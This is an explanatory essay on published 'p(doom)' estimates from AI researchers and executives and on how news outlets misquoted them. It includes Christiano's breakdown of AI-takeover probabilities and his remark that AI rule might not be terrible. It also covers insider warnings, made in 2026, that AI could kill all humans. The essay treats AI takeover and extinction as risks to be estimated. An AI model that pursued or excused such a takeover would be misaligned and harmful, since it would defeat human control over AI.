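Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to work on more theoretical problems in alignment. He was running a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, when he appeared on Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency. The episode, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, came out on 24 April 2023 and has a chapter of about two minutes titled "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI".

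Three days later, he published a post called "My views on 'doom'". He wrote that people often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome, and that this question had many versions with different answers. He then answered several versions, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reprints his answers. "Powerful AI" here means AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. Each indented row is part of the row above it.

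| What Christiano gave a probability for | Figure |
|---|---|
| "an AI takeover" | 22% |
| – "humans build AI systems that take over" | 15% |
| – the AI that humans build doesn't take over, but "builds even smarter AI" and a takeover comes later | 7% |
| "most humans die within 10 years of building powerful AI" | 20% |
| – "because of an AI takeover" | 11% |
| – "for non-takeover reasons", such as "more destructive war or terrorism" | 9% |
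| "humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years | 46% |
| – "some other way" of messing it up, such as "creating a permanent dystopia" | 15% |

Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points, mass death without a takeover for 9, and everything else for 15. Christiano wrote that he wouldn't describe deaths from a war soon after the arrival of powerful AI as "from AI", though he doubted most people would find the distinction comforting. By his figures, most people would survive about half of takeovers, and he thought a world under AI rule "may not even be an objectively terrible future".

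The ten years have no fixed dates because they begin when powerful AI exists. In his Dwarkesh interview, he gave a 40 percent chance of AI arriving by 2040. Assuming again that he meant the same kind of AI, the chance that it arrives by then and most humans die within ten years of its arrival is 0.40 × 0.20, or 8 percent. A reader in 2023 who wanted to estimate the risk by 2050 would have needed to start from roughly that number and add a little for AI that arrives in the 2040s.

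He asked readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only the 15 percent figure had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that.

### The headlines of 3 May

The press covered the podcast six days after the post appeared. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end* (2023) reports that the hosts asked Christiano how likely he thought a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was. He gave "something like a 10-20% chance of AI takeover", with many or most humans dead. He said he expected a slower transition than Yudkowsky did, taking perhaps a year, and that many things might "feel like AI problems" because they would happen so soon after people built AI. Overall, he said, there was maybe "a 50/50 chance of doom"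 soon after AI reaches human level.

Christiano gave the hosts two figures for two questions. They had asked about AI taking over and killing people, and he put that at 10 to 20 percent. The closest figure in his post is 11 percent, for most humans dying because of a takeover. His 50 percent was for a broader question he had introduced himself, about anything that ruins the future soon after human-level AI arrives. It corresponds to the 46 percent in the post, and the difference is well within the day-to-day variation in his estimates.

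In Fortune, *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) quotes both figures and uses the one for takeover in its headline, which in full also gives the outcome, many or most "humans dead". The article places the calamity "in the near future", although Christiano's period began with human-level AI, whenever that came.

In the Independent article *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*, Cuthbertson (2023) reported the broader figure and left out the 10 to 20 percent. The article does say that the 50/50 chance applies once AI reaches human ability, but the only meaning it gives for "doom" is "the destruction of humanity". Readers would reasonably have concluded that Christiano saw a 50 percent chance of everyone dying once such AI existed. In the post, he gave a 20 percent chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful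 AI.

Both headlines used figures that Christiano had given in the same conversation. Anyone who read only the headlines could have concluded that he had changed his mind that day, or that one of the papers had misquoted him.

Christiano's "most humans" became all humans in some later accounts, mostly where writers paraphrased him. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, dropped the lower end of his range from the headline and introduced the story as a warning about "the end of humanity", then quoted his words about many or most. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, which relied on Business Insider, gave about 50 percent for "the doom of humankind". A widely read online list of p(doom) figures puts him at 50 percent, and its note changes his 20 percent for most humans dying to about 20 percent for human extinction. Hoffman, promoting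 the episode for Bankless in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a "catastrophic outcome for the human race". That is vaguer than what Christiano had said, but not more extreme.

Christiano explained under his post that by "most" humans he meant more than half, which with a world population of eight billion could leave nearly four billion survivors. He亦 blurred "most" and "all" himself before journalists did. When he added up his 46 percent, he relabelled the 9 percent for most humans dying without a takeover as "additional extinction probability". After a reader asked about his definitions, he agreed that he had been imprecise.

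Careful readers had trouble with his numbers too. One commenter on the post, who put the chance of an irreversibly ruined future at 80 to 90 percent, was surprised that Christiano's estimate was 46 percent, having thought it was closer to 20. The commenter had probably mistaken one of his takeover estimates for his estimate of doom.

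## How sources answer, deflect or refuse

Most people answer the question less fully than Christiano did, giving one percentage or a range, or describing the risk in words. Even people who give a figure may dislike the question. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when the site's co-founder Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom) at a conference that September, Amodei replied "I really hate that term" and then gave his figure of 25 percent.

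### A figure with its working

Bengio gave ABC News a figure for each of the three steps behind his 20 percent: 50 percent for AI reaching human-level ability within a decade, more than 50 percent for large-scale attacks on humanity by AI or its users, and "maybe 50 per cent" for holding such attacks off. If the attacks that humanity fails to hold off are the catastrophe, then:

P(doom) = 0.5 × P(AI turned against humanity) × 0.5

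If the middle step is exactly 50 percent, the total is 12.5 percent. Bengio's 20 percent requires a middle step of 80 percent, which is consistent with "more than 50" but well above it. The middle figure could be lower if he also allowed for AI that arrives after the decade is over. The online list that puts Christiano at 50 percent quotes Bengio's first two steps but omits the third. Readers who multiply those two will get more than 25 percent and may conclude that Bengio contradicted himself.

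The exact total mattered little to Bengio's plans. He said that even a 0.1 percent chance of doom would have been enough for him to devote the rest of his life to preventing it. *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasons similarly but with a higher threshold. It argues that a 5 percent chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough reason to try to get AI development paused, and that differences above that level seldom affect what to do. On this view, a source's number only has to be good enough to tell which side of the threshold the risk is on.

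### Answers that leave most of the scale open

Jan Leike gave a p(doom) of 10 to 90 percent in 2023, when he led alignment research at OpenAI. Katja Grace gave the same range. In odds, the range is 1:9 to 9:1, so the top is 81 times the bottom. A reporter might use the midpoint, but 50 percent would be the reporter's own estimate, because Leike didn't say the middle of his range was more likely than the ends.

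A range this wide may mean that the speaker's estimate changes from day to day, or that the speaker has never tried to settle on one. It can also be a claim about how confident anyone should be. Holden Karnofsky used the same limits that way in 2022, when he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover, if people built very powerful AI soon, below 10 percent or above 90. He was admitting ignorance, but his position also commits him to thinking that Dean Ball, at below 0.1 percent, and Max Tegmark, at above 90, are both too sure of themselves. His range therefore provides the one bit of information that Shapira says he wants from the question.

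A journalist learns much less from the answer "more than zero". Sam Altman was the guest on the October 2025 premiere of MD MEETS (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*), a podcast hosted by Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer. The online list records Altman's answer as more than zero, with a note that he called the risk "big enough to take seriously". The same list puts the software engineer Grady Booch at about zero, because he compared doom to all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him. The chance of that is also more than zero, so only the words "big enough to take seriously" distinguish Altman's answer from Booch's. How big that is depends on the listener, and Bengio would take a risk of a tenth of a percent seriously.

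Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026), "It's not zero." She added that anything beyond that was "just me guessing", which she put down to being an engineer. Ibrahim had signed a 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserves the same seriousness as nuclear war, and she still thought it would be irresponsible not to discuss it. But her answer doesn't show whether she thinks the risk is one in ten or one in a million. Any p(doom) is a guess, so her objection applies to everyone who gives one.

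### Pichai and Hassabis on the same podcast

Lex Fridman asked two of Google's most senior people for their p(doom) in the summer of 2025, and neither gave him a number. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai reasoned that although it is hard to organize all of humanity, everyone would at some point agree to bring p(doom) down if it became high. He called this a "self-modulating aspect". He thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but had faith that people would rise to meet it.

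Fridman asked how likely doom is, and Pichai told him what people would do if it were likely. His answer is consistent if "underlying risk" means the risk before anyone responds. The overall risk would then be that risk multiplied by the chance that the response fails, and he gave no figure for either. PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) led with the idea that people would respond to a high risk, and called his position "nuanced". When Kevin Roose asked Pichai on Hard Fork in 2023 for the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, he began by saying there was "a spectrum of possibilities".

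Pichai's argument that a high p(doom) would lead people to prevent catastrophe holds only if they learn of the danger in time. As chief executive of Google, he is unusually well placed to tell them, so if he is right, he has a good reason to publish his own estimate. Fridman didn't press him, but praised the answer and suggested comparing p(doom) with AI to p(doom) without it, since AI might save people from other dangers.

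Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, refused to give a number when Lex Fridman asked for his p(doom). In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Fridman called it a "ridiculous question" and explained p(doom) as the probability that human civilization destroys itself, without mentioning AI. Hassabis replied that he had no number, because giving one would imply "a level of precision that is not there". He said only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible".

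After declining to give Lex Fridman a number, Hassabis said he was unsure what the technology will be able to do, how fast it will advance and how controllable it will be. He thought research on the risks probably needed ten times the present effort. When Fridman asked whether he worried more about people abusing AI or about AI itself, he said the two were equally important but would arise on different timescales. Listeners learned more from this refusal than from Lina Khan's unexplained 15 percent, but they still could not tell whether Hassabis would consider 2 percent or 40 percent closer to the truth.

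A year earlier, Hassabis had given Hard Fork another reason. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* paraphrases him as saying that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree, which indicates that nobody knows, so putting a probability on the risk is nonsense. Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Bengio. Their disagreement is a good reason for an outsider to distrust a very high or very low number, but a weaker reason to have no number. Subjective probabilities are meant for cases where nobody knows, which is why the passenger could still settle on 55 percent when her brother disagreed with her about their sister's plans.

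### Whether a number claims too much

Hassabis worries that a figure will sound more exact than the knowledge behind it. Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer a figure both because he objected to the social norm and because he was "not particularly confident" in his answer. The usual reply to this concern about precision is to give a range. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends that most people answer with something like "somewhere between X and Y", and never be more precise than they have grounds to be. It also recommends a range over phrases like "very unlikely", which mean different things to different people.

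A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* argued that these figures are accurate to within a factor of ten at best. On that basis, an honest range would run from a tenth of the figure to ten times the figure, which for almost any p(doom) means from nearly nothing to near certainty. Another commenter replied that errors in a probability should be measured in odds. A p(doom) of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Ten times lower is 1 to 90, or about 1 percent, and ten times higher is 10 to 9, or about 53 percent. That range is very wide, but it still excludes both Ball's and Tegmark's estimates. Hassabis could have given a similar range without implying much precision, although the errors in such estimates may be more than tenfold.

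Yudkowsky thinks that forcing intuitions about AI catastrophe into numerical form "may do violence to your own mind", and says he avoids it himself. He describes these beliefs as rough log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), a scale on which moving from 1 to 10 percent is about as big a step as moving from 50 to 92 percent. He also says most people have never had the basic calibration training needed to give a meaningful figure.

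One commenter had often heard this from Yudkowsky but had never seen him defend it at length. The commenter wanted a defense that addressed the obvious benefits of numbers, which are clarity and the chance to check several of them against each other. Bengio's numbers, for example, imply that his middle step is about 80 percent, and an interviewer could have asked whether he meant that. If he had told ABC that each step was "fairly likely", there would have been nothing to check. This kind of check requires several connected numbers, so it isn't possible when a source gives only a single figure, such as 20 percent.

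### An event that depends on what people do

In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (January 2024), the blogger Isaac King first objects that people who use the term may be arguing about different things. One may doubt that large language models can ever lead to AGI, another that AGI would quickly become superintelligence, and a third that superintelligence would be hard to align. All three may give a low p(doom), but an argument that changes one person's estimate may be irrelevant to the others.

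A commenter on King's post described two people who both expect AI to take control without killing everyone. One counts that as doom and gives a p(doom) of 90 percent. The other counts only extinction, gives 5 percent, and accepts losing control in exchange for AI's benefits. A reader who saw only the two numbers could not tell that the disagreement is about whether such a future would be bad.

The remedy is to name the event. One commenter on Yudkowsky's advice considered "What's your P(AI takeover)" a perfectly reasonable question and thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. King would probably not object. He wants people to drop "p(doom)" but approves of explicit probabilities, and he recommends that people who understand them say exactly which events they mean.

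Naming the event doesn't address Yudkowsky's first complaint, that the probability should depend on what people do. He suggests asking instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* tried to answer. If AGI requires models many times larger than today's, the commenter would want a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. If someone could build AGI for under $50 million using a few simple ideas, perhaps no policy would be enough. This answer conveys, as a percentage could not, what the commenter believes about the technology and what governments would have to do about it.

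Others found the question hard to use. They asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, and why a single policy had to be enough when several partial ones might work together. One pointed out that no policy simply prevents extinction, and asked whether he wanted the risk reduced to 50, 10, 1 or 0 percent. So his question also requires a probability. Another commenter compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for 50 years, and preferred to ask which policies best support peace, and how.

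A forecast can allow for what people are likely to do, as Christiano's all-things-considered figures did. Most people, including podcast hosts and columnists, can estimate the probability much as they would estimate the chance of rain, because their own choices make almost no difference to it. That approach doesn't work for Altman, Hassabis or Pichai, whose decisions about what to build and release will help determine the outcome. If one of them gave a high figure, he would have to explain why he was still building AI. That may be part of why company leaders prefer "non-zero", though none of the three has said so. For people in their position, one commenter's alternative seems better: "Don't tell me what it is. What would change your p(doom)?"

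### A badge and a distraction

Yudkowsky also complains that the number has become "some sort of weird astrological sign". He says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading AI timelines at parties, and had just begun to succeed when they invented p(doom) to trade instead. But L'Express and others credit him with popularizing the term. A LessWrong member called Orthonormal held him partly responsible because Yudkowsky's April Fools' Day essay "Death with Dignity" had discussed humanity's chances in log-odds. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about fighting to improve the odds and never tried to give an absolute number.

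King calls p(doom) a shibboleth, a word that members of a group use to recognize each other. People worried about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses it, and their opponents call them "doomers". He fears that once worried people become a single named group, outsiders can dismiss all of them when one makes a bad argument. Another critic of the term had noticed people with high numbers advising others to ignore anyone with a low number, and vice versa. Anyone who follows that advice will mostly hear from people who already agree with them.

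A commenter answered King that the belief is a far stronger badge than the word. Most listeners will think that somebody who says AI may well kill everyone has joined a side, whatever term they use. King was not convinced, because he thinks people react more to phrases than to ideas. He pointed to people who reject the label "effective altruist" but still try to give to effective charities. He is probably right about the word, and little is lost by dropping it. Amodei told Axios that he hated the term but gave his number anyway. The badge objection is therefore a better reason to rephrase the question than to refuse it.

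The complaint that a number displaces the argument is harder to answer. A commenter in the discussion of Yudkowsky's advice regards a probability as a summary of someone's thoughts, and sees as little point in calculating with it as in rearranging the grammar of an essay's last sentence. The commenter leaves numbers out of LessWrong posts because otherwise about half the replies will be about the number. Shapira's practice of asking for a number early and spending the rest of the interview on the reasons is the best reply available, but it depends on the interviewer. Refusing to give a number doesn't guarantee an argument either. Hassabis's refusal led to a useful exchange about misuse and loss of control because Fridman asked a good follow-up question. When Pichai didn't give a number, Fridman didn't pursue the argument.

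### The case for answering

King points out that campaigners alerted the world to climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without centering the discussion on specific probabilities. He thinks that combining a strange claim about AI with an unfamiliar way of stating beliefs will put listeners off both. For a general audience, he recommends sentences like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." A commenter objected that this invites the reply that all technology is risky and people are still alive, and saw no way to answer that without probabilities. King conceded that probabilities may be needed at that point, but preferred to let the other side bring them up.

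The commenter's objection applies even more strongly to interviews with company leaders. Altman calls the risk "big enough to take seriously", Hassabis calls it "probably non-negligible", Pichai calls it "pretty high" before anyone responds, and Ibrahim says it is "not zero". The four could agree completely, or one could be thinking of 1 percent and another of 40. That would be a very large disagreement among people who make decisions about the same technology, three of them at the same company, but readers couldn't detect it from these phrases and reporters wouldn't know to ask about it.

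One advantage of vague words like "serious" is that readers know they could mean many things, whereas two people who both say 10 percent may wrongly believe they agree. But an interviewer can clear this up by asking what the 10 percent refers to, and will usually get a better answer than by asking what "serious" means.

The question can also bring out views that people don't volunteer. A researcher who thinks humanity will probably not survive may be cheerful and talk mostly about technical work, because they are tired of repeating that view or don't want to sound like a propagandist. They will often say it when asked for a number, even if they complain about p(doom) first.

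### Jacob Coxon's charge

Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that those building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private.

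Two colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his figure of more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may become too capable for people to check unaided, wrote that AI could cause human extinction or something similarly bad within a few years. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. These posts are good evidence that people at Anthropic are very worried, but weaker evidence that they understate their worry to reporters, because neither quoted post mentions what executives tell the press.

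Axios's own reporting offers some support. Its reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months, and found them "increasingly spooked". But public statements had become darker too. Six days before Coxon resigned, Altman told Axios in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". At Coxon's own company, Amodei had publicly given a 25 percent chance of a very bad outcome a year earlier, so if he was softening his view, his private estimate must have been higher.

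Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI suspect the opposite, that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract favorable regulation. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, and Axios itself described them as vague and impossible to validate. Coxon's post didn't name an executive or compare anyone's private and public remarks. Such a comparison would be easier if more executives had given figures, because 5 percent on a podcast would plainly conflict with 40 percent over dinner, while "non-zero" is consistent with both.

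## How an answer becomes a headline

A source who gives a figure has little control over how others use it. Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger have each given figures that outlets around the world reprinted, and enough of their original words are on record to compare with the coverage.

### Hinton's 10 to 20 percent

In June 2024, Hinton took questions at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. He said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50 percent. "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less," he explained, and he offered 10 to 20 percent as a plausible figure that allowed for the opinions of everybody he knew. So the range he gives in public takes other people's opinions into account, and it is less than half of what he said he thought himself.

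Six months later, Hinton was a guest on Today, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, which the former finance minister Sajid Javid was guest-hosting. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a report in the Greek newspaper Eleftheros Typos, includes the key exchange. Asked whether he had revised his estimates, Hinton replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%" (translated back from the Greek). Javid remarked that the chances seemed to be going up, and Hinton said that if anything they were, because people had never had to deal with anything more intelligent than themselves.

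Hinton had given two slightly different answers within a few seconds, and the headlines followed Javid's prompt. Irish Examiner's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* uses a bookmaker's term for a rising probability. Macao News (2024) wrote that he had "upped" his prediction from 10 percent to as much as 20. Consumers' Association of Penang's *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations*, a repost of another outlet's story, opens with Hinton's belief that the chances "are growing". None of the three opens with his statement that he hadn't really changed his mind.

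"Shortens odds" is defensible, since Hinton did agree with Javid. But he had already given the same 10 to 20 percent at METR in June, so the range wasn't new in December. The Irish Examiner compared it with an older figure of 10 percent. It described the older figure as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome for humanity" and the 10 to 20 percent as the chance of human extinction. If the two descriptions meant different things, the comparison would be invalid. More likely the writer was avoiding repetition, which is good style in most news stories but can leave readers unsure which outcome a probability refers to.

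Eleftheros Typos described different outcomes in the text and headline of the same article. The text gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity, but the headline is a sentence in quotation marks meaning "In 30 years it may even wipe us out". In the printed exchange, Hinton mentions neither extinction nor thirty years. Both may come from another part of the interview, but the quotation marks present the sentence as a direct quote from him.

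Later retellings leave out some of the detail. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) introduces the subject with Hinton's "10–20% chance AI will lead to human extinction within the next three decades". That matches the December reports, but the article doesn't mention that Hinton had already lowered the figure to allow for people who disagreed with him. The omission matters because the article then gives the opinions of five experts, three of whom answer no to the question in its title, and a reader who lowers Hinton's estimate again in response will be counting the sceptics twice.

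### "Not an unreasonable estimate"

On 9 September 2026, Hinton appeared on Newsnight, a BBC current affairs programme. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked whether he believed there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. The percentage, the outcome and the period all came from Hubinger's post the night before.

NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* gives a full account of Hinton's reply. He said the risk was extremely difficult to estimate because nobody had faced anything like it. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said. "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." He also thought it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent. When Derbyshire repeated the part about 10 percent, he said "Yes", and she said, "Wow... oh my God."

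Newsnight then posted a clip on X, captioned with Derbyshire's restatement, the "Yes" and her reaction. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) reprinted the caption along with posts from people who found the moment chilling. So the BBC was the first outlet to drop the hedge. In her follow-up questions, Derbyshire asked how AI could kill everyone, which Hinton at first thought wasn't worth speculating about. She could have asked why 10 percent seemed reasonable to him and 1 percent foolish.

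The headline of NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* attributes those words to Hinton in quotation marks. They are closer to Derbyshire's restatement than to Hinton's own sentence, though Hinton agreed to the restatement. When an interviewer sums up a long answer and gets a "yes", the summary is much more quotable than the original, but the interviewer has chosen what it leaves out.

With the hedge, Hinton was saying that 10 percent is one answer a sensible person could give. Given what he said at METR, he might well have said the same about 30 percent. Dropping the hedge makes 10 percent look like his own estimate. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) has a photograph of Hinton under its headline, but "reaffirm" is stronger than "not unreasonable". The pioneer it quotes, Paul Christiano, had written that "most people could die",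 which also falls short of the extinction in the headline.

Infobae's headline also turned Hinton's guess about when AI will become smarter than people into a guess about when it will kill them. Hinton told Newsnight that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now "perhaps 10 years, perhaps less", according to Infobae's Spanish report, *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026). The headline links those years to his estimates of the risk of human extinction. But a Hebrew news report, Srugim's *"אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר*, describes the shortening period as the time until AI systems are smarter than people. Srugim's description fits much better, because someone who expected extinction in ten years would not call 10 percent a reasonable estimate of its probability.

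Both articles are more careful than their headlines. Infobae explains that Hinton offered the 10 percent as a figure he doesn't find illogical, not as a prediction. In Srugim's headline, he warns of a 10 percent chance of extinction, but Srugim reports in the second paragraph that he took care to qualify the number.

Hinton may have become more worried between the two BBC interviews, because 10 percent within a decade is a higher risk per year than 10 to 20 percent over thirty years. "Shortens odds" would have been a better headline in 2026 than in 2024 if Hinton had accepted Hubinger's figure as his own, but nobody asked him whether he did.

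### Amodei's 25 percent

When Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom) in September 2025, Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and, as Axios also reported, a "75% chance that things go really, really well".

The two figures add up to 100 percent, leaving no middle category for disappointing futures. Amodei may have been speaking loosely. If he meant the numbers literally, "really, really badly" has to cover everything short of a very good future, such as a lasting dictatorship or a ruined economy. Either way, his probability of extinction should be lower than 25 percent, unless he thinks every bad outcome kills everyone.

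In the same article, Axios supplied a narrower outcome, explaining the question as asking for the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". Amodei said he hated the term and then described the outcome in his own words, which looks like a correction. If he had answered without correcting the question, Axios could arguably have treated him as accepting its terms.

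Axios also reported that he had given 25 percent in the past, which was only the top of his earlier range of 10 to 25 percent. Three months before that article, Axios had quoted the full range but defined p(doom) as "the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity".

Other outlets interpreted the 25 percent differently. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* applies it in the headline to AI threatening "job losses and security risks", and near the end to "AI dooming us all". Amodei did talk about jobs in the interview, but he considers job losses much more likely than 25 percent. He had already warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, so the headline understates his worry about employment. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* says the phrase covers threats to "societal systems", existential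 risks and badly misused AI. The list is the writer's own, but it is about as broad as what Amodei said.

Dario Amodei discussed his 10 to 25 percent range again in a June 2026 interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. The summary on the transcript page, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), describes it as the chance of "civilizational collapse", which a large part of humanity might survive. Three months later, Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) defined p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction and listed Amodei at 10 to 25 percent.

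| Where the figure appeared | Figure | What it is given as the probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, June 2025 | 10–25% | superintelligent AI "destroys humanity" |
| Amodei's words in Axios, September 2025 | 25% | "things go really, really badly" |
| Windows Central, headline | 25% | AI threatening "job losses and security risks" |
| Windows Central, text | 25% | "AI dooming us all" |
| *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, June 2026 | 10–25% | "civilizational collapse" |
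| Shendruk, September 2026 | 10–25% | human extinction |

A writer can also change the meaning of a figure without changing the quotation. In September 2026, Axios wrote that influential people had echoed Hubinger's position on extinction for years, and gave Amodei's 25 percent as an example. It quoted "really, really badly" correctly, but most readers will assume the phrase refers to extinction because the paragraph is about people who expect a substantial chance of it.

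Amodei has since moved away from such figures. Anderson Cooper of CNN asked him about Hubinger's estimate a few days after Coxon resigned, and Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* gives his reply at length. He said he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because they were an easy way to express the idea, but that a 10 percent chance "sounds like it's a roll of the dice". He would rather say that the chance of something going wrong is very low if the industry takes the right paths and could be higher than 10 percent if it takes the wrong ones.

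He didn't give a probability for either path, but made-up ones show what he was getting at. Suppose the risk is 2 percent on the right path and 40 percent on the wrong one, and let w be the chance that the world takes the wrong one. Then:

P(doom) = 0.02 × (1 − w) + 0.40 × w

An overall figure of 10 percent implies that w is about 0.21, and 25 percent implies about 0.61. On these assumptions, Amodei's whole range could come from uncertainty about what companies and governments will do, even if he had no doubts about the technology. Readers could not tell this from any of the six descriptions in the table.

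### Hubinger's "more than 10 percent"

Coxon wrote in his resignation post that AI developers think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade ends, but he gave no probability. Hubinger gave one in a reply that Axios printed alongside the post. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and then, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and he described the risk from existing models as low.

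The two men had therefore made different claims with different deadlines, and only Hubinger had given a probability. Some outlets merged the claims. L'Express reported that Coxon was convinced there was a 10 percent probability of AI killing all humans within 10 years, attributing his colleague's estimate to him and dropping the "more than". The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number and Coxon's deadline into a forecast that neither man had made. The bullet points directly underneath attribute each claim to the right person.

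Briefly News' *Shut It Down* names Hubinger correctly but calls him a former Anthropic employee in both the headline and the text. This is worse than an ordinary mistake about a job title, because readers use a speaker's position to judge motives. They may suspect someone who has left a company of holding a grudge, or admire them for giving up a well-paid job. Hubinger still led a team there, and he was telling the public that his employer had no plan for the problem his team works on. Briefly News also praises him for "a precise probability", but "more than 10 percent" is only a lower limit.

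The deadline was easy to get wrong because "the next decade" and "this decade" sound similar. From September 2026, the next decade runs until September 2036, while this decade ends in about four years at most. Axios opened its report by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That is right for Coxon and roughly right for Samuel Marks, who wrote of "the next few years", but wrong for Hubinger. Another headline, *Lawmakers blast AI companies after researcher warns of human extinction by 2030*, survives on an aggregator's page, which credits it to AInauten. It includes Coxon's deadline but omits his "could".

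Shendruk made the same mistake in an article that criticises the number for having no data behind it. She quotes Hubinger's post correctly, but a few sentences later refers to "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030". If the risk is constant, 10 percent over ten years is only about 4 percent over four years, so changing the date more than doubled the claim she was attacking. The mistake doesn't weaken her objection, which would apply equally to either figure, but it shows how easily a writer can get the time period wrong, even with the original quotation on the same page.

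Journalists also attributed one speaker's deadline to another. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* has Coxon warning about extinction "within the next decade", which was Hubinger's timeframe. The full headline of International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* ends with "Could Threaten Humanity This Decade", which was Coxon's timeframe. Amodei had told Cooper that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and the headline writer seems to have taken that as agreement about the date. The article itself explains that Amodei resisted putting a single number on the risk.

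### The chance that AI "could"

The most common change to Hubinger's post, and the hardest to notice, was combining a probability of more than 10 percent with the phrase "could kill all humans". Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reprints the opening of the BBC's report, which states that he believes there is a greater than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade. GDN Online ran the same opening almost word for word. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also combined the two.

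Hubinger had said that "AI could kill all humans" in one sentence and given his estimate of the chance that it will, ">10%", in the next. Joining them produces a 10 percent chance that AI could kill everyone. Taken literally, that is the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is only the first half of Liron Shapira's question. This chance is never smaller than P(doom).

Someone who read these headlines literally would therefore think Hubinger's p(doom) was lower than it is. If AI had a 12 percent chance of becoming able to kill everyone, and a one-in-two chance of then doing so, the probability of doom would be 6 percent. Most readers probably understood what he meant. But anyone who wants to use the number in a calculation, or compare it with Bengio's three steps, needs to know whether it is the probability that AI will be able to kill everyone or the probability that it will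 do so.

*Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), published by Fox Business, omits the "could". It sounds more alarming than the BBC's version but is closer to what Hubinger meant. The page's separate title, which appears in browser tabs and search results, is less fair. It describes a senior Anthropic official who "admits" the risk, which presents Hubinger's opinion as a fact.

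Two outlets went further and put the combined sentence in quotation marks as Hubinger's words, PinkNews in the headline of *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* and Financial Express in the second paragraph of *AI could kill all humans*. Both articles also quote his real words, so readers can see that the sentence isn't among them.

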